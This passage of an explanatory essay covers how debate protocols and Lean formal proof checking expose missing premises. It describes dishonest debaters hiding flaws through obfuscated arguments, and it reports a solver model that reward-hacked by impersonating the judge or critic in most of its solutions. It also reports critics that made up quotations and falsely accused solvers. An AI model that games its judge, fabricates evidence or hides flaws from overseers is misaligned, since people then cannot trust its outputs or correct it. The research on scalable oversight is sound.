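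The choice of rule still matters. A transfer of −100 obeys the equally sensible-sounding rule "The total amount of money must stay the same", because the receiver loses exactly what the sender gains. If a reviewer listed only that rule, the program would pass every test and still let people take each other's money.

#### A list written by a model

An AI model could also write the list. Before seeing the proof, it would state everything that a proof of the theorem must establish. None of the studies above tried this with mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that models were much worse at producing complete lists than at judging single items, but GPT-5.1 nearly closed that gap when it could reason first. A model that takes a premise for granted may both leave it off the list and fail to notice that the proof omits it. Using one model to write the list and another to check the proof might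 help if they don't take the same things for granted.

Even a complete list wouldn't reveal every gap. A reviewer who listed what Wiles's proof needed in 1993 would have included an upper bound on the size of the Selmer group, and would have found a construction in the manuscript that was supposed to provide it. They would have discovered that the construction was incomplete only by working through it line by line, as the referees did.

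## Can debate expose a missing premise?

Wiles's referees found the gap in his proof by asking about everything they couldn't follow. Debate gives an AI system a reason to ask such questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system gains by exposing flaws in the other's statements.

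Debate could help expose missing premises because the judge no longer has to notice the gap. If the opponent points it out, the judge has a statement to examine.

### Splitting an argument until a person can judge it

A long proof or program doesn't fit into a few short statements, so researchers developed recursive debate. One system, the prover, defends a claim by splitting it into a few subclaims that should together establish it. The opponent picks the subclaim it thinks is wrong, and the prover splits that one. This repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check directly, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one.

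In a debate about the bank-transfer function that never checks whether the amount is positive, the prover might claim that the function is safe. The opponent answers that a transfer of −100 would take money from the receiver. The prover replies that all the code that calls the function rejects negative amounts. The opponent then names one piece of that code that it says does not. The judge has to read only that piece to decide who wins.

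Irving and colleagues drew an analogy between debate and complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps only in an astronomical amount of time. Perfect play is a strong assumption because it requires the debaters to find any flaw, however deep.

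The student's proof about √n shows what else the rules must allow. Its only premise is that √n increases, which is true, so an opponent that could attack only the written premises would lose. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Their rules also let a debater object that the other side's subclaims don't establish its conclusion. A debate about the student's proof could then go like this:

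1. The prover argues that √n increases and therefore tends to infinity.
2. The opponent objects that increasing isn't enough, because 1 − 1/n also increases and never gets above 1.
3. The prover challenges the objection, so the next round is about the objection alone.
4. The judge works out a few terms of 1 − 1/n, sees why they increase but stay below 1, and rules for the opponent.

The opponent turned the gap into a statement about a different sequence, which the judge could easily check without thinking of boundedness or even knowing much about √n. A prover that expects this objection has a reason to include the line about M² from the start.

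Debate can expose a missing premise only if the opponent knows about the gap. If the two debaters are copies of one model and both take it for granted that √n is unbounded, neither will mention it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat the lack of an objection as a sign that there was no obvious one. Under that rule, a premise that both debaters overlook may look safer to the judge than it would have without a debate.

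### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could avoid refutation by being vague. One of their examples involves counting primes. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but suppose a debater claims there are five. The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The argument works only if the two ranges don't overlap, and the debater hasn't said whether they do. If the opponent attacks the second count, the debater can say the range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent attacks the addition, the debater can say the range starts after 5.

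Cross-examination prevents this. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second count is wrong. If it answers that the range includes 5, the argument has counted 5 twice. The opponent can question several copies and show the judge any contradiction. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

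The same method could reveal which unstated rule an author used. If an author writes that a product is "divisible by 2 and by 3, so it is divisible by 6", the unstated rule is that a number divisible by two others is divisible by their product. An opponent could ask whether the author means this rule to cover all pairs of divisors or only pairs with no common factor. If the author answers "all pairs", the opponent could show the judge that 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24.

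Human debaters can't be saved and copied like AI models, so Barnes and colleagues approximated the rule by backtracking. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the earlier round, settled the meaning and replayed the debate from there.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

For most of these debates, the team used puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In later rounds, the team chose judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

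In 2020 Barnes, Christiano and others reported a problem they couldn't fix, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion, and therefore some step, was wrong, but not which step.

Their recipe for such an argument is simple. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, and argue:

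1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, of which 127 are true, and neither debater knows which one is false. A judge who checks one of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

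The team built arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In the early rounds, they couldn't tell which half of an argument contained the mistake, and they could find it reliably only by going through every claim. This is a demonstration by the team that designed the arguments, not a measured rate, and they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

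The honest debater gains nothing by saying "one of these 128 steps is wrong", even though it's true, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge would see a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably has a flaw, and another who says it probably doesn't. If judges accepted the complaint, they would have to reject every long argument, and if they dismissed it, they would let through arguments with a single well-hidden flaw.

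Prime numbers again give an example. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that such a number is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X apart from itself. Both debaters know that one of these two claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies. Doing this over enough rounds would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater, however, can say that the proof that the test works must contain an error, without saying where. The team didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, since the two arguments look so different, but the dishonest physics arguments looked much like honest ones.

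The team concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters would be able to find even a single flaw in it by searching, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. A long proof may satisfy neither condition, because one missing premise can invalidate it and the debaters may not be able to find the gap.

The problem is less severe when the honest debater has a counterexample to the conclusion. The debater can then show the judge that the conclusion is false without locating the gap. It may even find the gap by checking each line of the proof against the counterexample until it reaches the first false one. Obfuscation is more of a danger when the debater's reasons for doubt are hard to convey, such as an expert's experience with many similar problems. It is also a danger when the conclusion is true but the proof doesn't establish it, because then no counterexample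 exists.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to make "one of these steps is wrong" a position that a debater can defend. They first published the idea in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The opponent becomes an estimator, which never has to point to a flaw. The debate has these steps:

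1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
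5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gets a reward that grows with the size of the error. If it is wrong, it gets a penalty. In the last round, the judge's answer determines the size of the error. In earlier rounds, the size depends on how the estimator's probability for a claim compares with the one implied by its probabilities for the subclaims.

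In the argument with 128 claims, the estimator can detect that the conclusion is false but not why. It can report that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 127/128 chance of being true. Suppose, for simplicity, that the debate goes straight to the judge. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it picks a claim at random and challenges its probability as too low. It is right in 127 cases out of 128, gaining 1/128 each time, and loses 127/128 in the remaining case. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from everyone.

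But a dishonest estimator can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose all 128 claims are true and the prover knows it. The prover can pick any claim and correctly say that the estimator's probability for it is too low, but it gains only 1/128. The estimator loses almost nothing, even though it was completely wrong about the conclusion.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that an honest prover can win only when its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if small errors in its subclaims grow by at most a factor of ρ. That is, if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of differing from its true value, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing.

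- If a conclusion needs all 128 claims, an error probability of 1/128 on each is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 128.
- If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies, and two-thirds of them support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

A low ρ is good, but most mathematical proofs have a high ρ because they need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as a likely example of arguments that depend too precisely on each subclaim. They suggest that future systems could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for less exact ones. If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is sound. This errs on the side of safety, since an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover when the argument is unstable. But it means the best-known reply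 to the obfuscated arguments problem excludes most derivations in which a single missing premise matters.

Splitting the proof differently doesn't solve this. The estimator's workload grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the prover would have to split a 128-step proof into only a few subclaims per round. If it halves the proof each round, ρ is only 2, but that factor compounds over seven rounds to 2⁷, which is again 128.

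The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the correct answers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train one. They used two copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as prover and estimator, gave them reading-comprehension questions, and had larger models judge the final claims. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave no useful information, and they didn't become more truthful. Guan and Hou argue that the problem isn't just the models' size. But these models are tiny, and the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

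### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the opponent shows that the split is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

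Suppose the prover claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support its view, and says that 66 of them do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one. If the prover had said that only 50 papers supported it, a single wrong paper would have overturned the majority, and the opponent would have won by pointing out how sensitive the claim was.

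The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, or even to estimate any probabilities. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them. This gives the protocol two advantages over prover-estimator debate:

- The guarantee holds for every individual question. Prover-estimator debate promises good results only on average over many questions.
- Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach through training.

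A prover with a false claim is guaranteed to lose with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching the false claim. If each paper's reliability rested on 99 others in the same way, six rounds would give the opponent at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning each debate, while the lowest level would contain more than 900 billion claims. Running a few thousand debates is a lot of work, but far less than checking every claim at that level.

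The method does much worse on proofs. If a proof needs all 64 of its steps and the prover keeps halving it, ρ is 2 in each of six rounds. One debate then has a one in 64 chance of reaching a single bad step, the same as a random spot check. A 90% chance of reaching it would take 147 debates. A judge who can assess the steps would do better to read all 64.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption. A much better protocol would have to relax this assumption, but the known methods for doing so would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgment.

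The guarantee also assumes that the answers to the subclaims settle the original claim. Suppose a prover splits "√n tends to infinity" into "√n is never negative" and "√n increases". Both are true, so the judge will agree with the prover whichever one the opponent picks, even though the two together don't establish the claim. Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring an agreed test that rejects any split whose subclaims don't settle the claim. A debater who proposes such a split loses. They assume that people can easily verify that the test works. But deciding whether a split is good enough is the same as deciding whether a premise is missing, so the guarantee applies only once someone has checked for missing premises.

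The prover can open its inference to attack by adding a third subclaim, "every increasing sequence tends to infinity", which is false and which the opponent can then pick. Barnes and colleagues' rules had a similar effect because they let debaters object to the inference as well as to the subclaims. In both cases, the debate can expose the missing premise only after someone has made the inference itself open to challenge.

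### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a September 2026 proposal, uses one model instead of two debaters. The model makes a claim, and a person questions it. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed to meet a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. The person can ask for clarification, but the model's answers, however persuasive, only guide later checks and don't count as evidence.

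A check counts only if the reviewer knows a lower bound on the chance that it would expose a false claim, whatever the model says. For example, a model might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If there are 20 requirements and the reviewer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails at least one time in 20. To bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the reviewer would need 59 passed checks, each chosen at random from all 20, so it would be quicker to check every requirement once. Random checks are more useful when each one is more likely to catch an error. One random test of whether a program has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such tests.

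These figures assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The proposal also allows for mistakes, which create a trade-off because each extra check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Splitting a review into small pieces doesn't guarantee reliable judgments. The proposal cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Recursive debate also depends on people being able to judge a small piece without seeing the rest.

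Requiring passed checks is a good defence against a persuasive model, but it's hard to apply to missing premises. The schedule's 20 requirements are all on a list, but an unstated premise isn't. Nobody knows the chance that a random question about a proof would expose one, so the reviewer can't tell how strong the evidence from a passed check is. The proposal leaves this probability to be determined for each application.

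The researchers tried a related method on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second AI model in place of the person. With some pairs of models, the answers that the second model accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest, but with other pairs they weren't. In two further tests, the second model rejected most attempts to defend a deliberately wrong answer. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably a person could do the checks.

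### Early debate experiments used hidden texts

In most early experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. Debates of one or two turns didn't help judges answer questions about it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters and longer debates. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

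*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, replaced the human debaters with AI models. To make the models more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the best. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% without any help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which is necessary if training through debate is to make models more truthful.

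However, these debates helped largely because the debaters could quote the story. A debater trying to expose a missing premise has no passage to quote. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton also tested debate on mathematics, logic and programming, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

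### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, it also judged solutions after hearing only the solver's side. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

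| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, it's hard to separate these explanations from the general ability of the models. In a later summary that adds mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers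 say the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, often by giving them something concrete, such as an input on which a program failed. This is promising for finding missing checks in code, because a transfer of −100 is such an input. The critic's opening objection provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A single critique also takes less work than a full debate.

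### Training critics that point out skipped steps

In the study most relevant to missing steps, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. They rewarded it when a weaker model judged its final answer to be correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

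In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained with the correct answers instead of a judge. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small. The bigger benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without the correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

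Kenton and colleagues noticed that critics learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and claims it hadn't justified, and that the judge found these objections convincing. This suggests that training can lead a critic to look for gaps without anyone telling it where they are. But they observed this by reading examples, and they didn't count how many of the gaps the critics found.

The judge also had to assess the final answer, not the reasoning. By that standard, the student's line about √n would count as correct, since √n does tend to infinity. A critic that persuaded the judge to reject the line by exposing the gap would earn a reward, but the judge's verdict would count as a mistake. A judge who noticed the gap would still have to work out whether the conclusion was true. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes judging much harder than spotting a flaw in one step.

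Some critics also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote long objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. That may be too short to explain a subtle gap. When the judge was weaker, the critics often made up quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge believed them. Adding a round in which the solver could reply helped the weaker judge but made no difference with the stronger one.

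### People were better at changing their minds than AI judges were

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken belief about the technology.

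In the main experiment, two copies of the model debated, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes, but their final accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, a sample too small to rule out that accuracy after the debate was no better than chance.

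Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. More worryingly, when groups of similar AI judges discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one. If this also happens with proofs, a judge that notices a missing premise may drop the objection after talking with judges that missed the gap.

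### Nobody has counted the gaps

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured whether the judge or the solver got the right answer. They did not measure how often debate led the judge to identify something missing from an argument. A judge who rejected a flawed solution because of an objection unrelated to its real flaw would still be scored as correct.

An experiment could fill this gap by deleting a needed premise from some derivations and leaving others intact. Judges would read each derivation with or without a critic and say what, if anything, was missing. FindTheFlaws, which pairs flawed solutions with explanations of their errors, could supply more natural cases. The intact derivations would be just as important as the flawed ones. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting solutions rejected. By late in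 training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, and a critic like that would report many gaps in a sound proof.

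## Does formal proof checking solve the problem?

A proof assistant can expose a gap that no reader has noticed. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

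As the author works, Lean displays the goals, which are the statements that still need a proof. Each line must either finish a goal or replace it with others that are enough to establish it. If any goal remains at the end, Lean rejects the proof. Here is the student's argument about √n, slightly simplified:

```
theorem sqrt_tends : Tendsto (fun n : ℕ => √(n : ℝ)) atTop atTop := by
  apply tendsto_atTop_atTop_of_monotone
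  · exact sqrt_increases
```

The first line states that √n tends to infinity. The second cites a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which says that an increasing sequence tends to infinity if it reaches or passes every number. Lean replaces the original goal with that theorem's two conditions. The third line proves the first condition by citing an earlier proof that √n increases. The student has nothing more to offer, so Lean stops with an error and displays the goal that is left:

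```
∀ b, ∃ n, b ≤ √n
```

In words, the missing step is that for every number b, some n has a square root of at least b. If the sequence were 1 − 1/n, the same goal would be impossible to prove. The student could try to avoid the second condition by writing their own rule, "every increasing sequence tends to infinity", but that rule would become a goal too.

Lean also catches gaps that aren't in any single step, such as a missing case. The false proof that n² − 1 is always divisible by 3 considers only remainders 1 and 2. In Lean, splitting the proof by remainder creates three goals, so the goal for remainder 0 is left unproved. Elaboration in ordinary language uses a similar idea, but a language model decides whether a justification is good enough.

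### The case missing from a 15,000-page proof

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The proof of this classification theorem fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

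In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the work, announced that the proof was complete, but it lacked a case, the quasithin groups. Gorenstein believed that a long manuscript by Geoffrey Mason settled this case, but Mason had never finished or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004. Their proof ran to 1,221 pages, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese account of the theorem's history. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because of a calculation error.

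A reader who checked every published page in 1983 would have found no false line about quasithin groups, because those pages didn't cover them. In Lean, the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would have remained an unproved goal until someone proved the quasithin case.

### What the formalisation found

Formalising a proof used to take years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the whole classification in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

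Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formalization exposed many problems in the published arguments, most of them minor. The problems included misprints, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. A dropped hypothesis is a missing premise. For example, a number divisible by both a and b is divisible by ab if a and b have no common factor. Someone who tried to prove this rule in Lean without the condition about common factors would get stuck at the step that needs it.

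Axiom also lists 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main parts of the proof. According to 虎嗅网, an argument that Walter published in 1986 relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49), so the problem was a false statement rather than a gap. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and proved a new result to avoid relying on the false claim.

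The figure of 34 isn't a count of gaps, because the largest item on the list wasn't a gap. But the project shows that formalisation finds both kinds of flaw, including one that specialists had missed for 40 years.

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, revealed much less. One of the company's internal models wrote more than 13 million lines in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof himself, compiled and checked the code. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he says that the proof follows the early literature and adds nothing mathematically. This isn't surprising, because the model worked from a 1995 account written after Wiles and Taylor had repaired the proof, so Lean never checked the version with the 1993 gap. If someone had tried to formalise the original manuscript, the upper bound on the Selmer group would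 have remained an unproved goal, just as it remained an unanswered question for the referees.

The formal proof also shows how Lean forces an author to cover every case. Its main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Other mathematicians had already formalised a proof for the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two arguments together cover every odd prime exponent. In an ordinary paper, a reader would have to notice that the main argument starts at 17 and check whether something else covers the smaller primes.

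Buzzard expects machines to flag more incomplete arguments as they check more of his field. Some papers rely on results "known to the experts", and he wants to see exactly what those results are. Human referees are least likely to question these missing premises, because referees are experts too.

### A theorem that says something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what people intended. The Lean manual says that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

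Buzzard gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code omits the premise that a, b and c are positive.

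Someone would soon notice this omission, since nobody can prove a false statement. Leaving out a premise makes a theorem stronger, so it becomes harder or impossible to prove. Mistakes that make a theorem weaker are more dangerous. Suppose someone defines "tends to infinity" as "for every M, some term is above M" and forgets to require later terms to stay above M. The sequence 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on then "tends to infinity", and Lean will accept a valid proof that it does.

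A much simpler mismatch is code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard reports that this is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, so it would be the reader's mistake to assume that Lean has checked a paper's main theorem because the paper comes with Lean code.

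*The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. In response to Buzzard's post, it compares 26 of the site's own Lean files with the pages that described them. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

The Lean manual describes a tool called comparator, which checks that a submitted proof establishes the intended theorem, as written by someone in a separate file. This prevents an author from quietly swapping in an easier theorem, but it doesn't help if the person who wrote the separate file forgot a condition.

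### Definitions that nobody has read

A formal theorem's meaning depends on the definitions behind it, even when the theorem looks right. The file that states Axiom's classification theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. As of November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully.

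He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable up to a point. If the code had defined the largest sporadic group incorrectly and so left the real one off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, if the definition of "sporadic" accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

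Definitions can also hide a premise that mathematicians would normally state. Mathlib defines any number divided by 0 as 0, so that division always has an answer. Lean therefore allows a proof to divide by something that might be 0. It requires a proof that the denominator isn't 0 only when a step uses a rule that depends on this, such as (a/b) × b = a. Most proofs soon use such a rule, but a theorem can include a fraction without needing one, and it may then mean something unexpected when the denominator is 0.

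### Axioms and specifications

An author can also get past an unproved goal by assuming it. The simplest way is to write "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. Another is to declare a new axiom. The talk *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean with the help of an axiom called "omitted", which makes every statement provable. Van Doorn used it openly, to leave out proofs that nobody had yet formalised. Adding "every increasing sequence tends to infinity" as an axiom would also make every statement provable, because it contradicts what Lean can prove about 1 − 1/n, and anything follows from a contradiction.

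Added axioms are easy to find, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use this command to distinguish a complete proof from a conditional one. But the command doesn't list premises in the theorem's own statement, such as "suppose that √n is unbounded", so a reader has to notice those.

Authors can make this easier by saying what they left out. *Finite groups that are the product of every pair of non-conjugate maximal subgroups are soluble* (2026) has a table showing which parts of its argument Lean or another proof assistant has checked and which rest on outside results, including the classification of finite simple groups and some computer calculations. It also states that nobody has formalised the main theorem from end to end.

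For software, the theorem is that a program meets its specification, but the specification may omit a requirement. If the specification for the bank transfer said only that the total must stay the same, Lean could prove this for every amount, which no number of tests could do. The proof would also cover a transfer of −100, which takes money from the recipient and gives it to the sender.

### Can the checker itself be wrong?

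AI models have become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response to several bugs discovered in Lean's kernel in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all. One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction.

Breitner (2026), who created the proof checker con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in a proof checker unless someone explicitly asked it to. Mathematicians used con-leche to help check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Now that several independent checkers are available, a missing premise is far more likely to be a problem with the statement or the definitions than an error the checker missed.

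### The written proof may still have the gap

Most people will read the proof in ordinary language, and the Lean version may differ from it. An AI model that translates the student's line about √n into Lean could add the missing step, just as a model that rewrites a proof into modules can. Lean would then accept the theorem, but the student's proof would still have its gap.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples of a model changing a written proof when asked to formalize it. In the first, the written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Asked to write the argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. In the second, the written proof was correct, but the model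 replaced it with a different one.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a certain function, but requires control of four more derivatives than it bounds. The closest result in the Lean code requires five more, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its content and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the code doesn't verify each lemma in the paper.

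They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. This result covers all possible texts, so we can infer little from it about how often a good model would mistranslate an ordinary proof.

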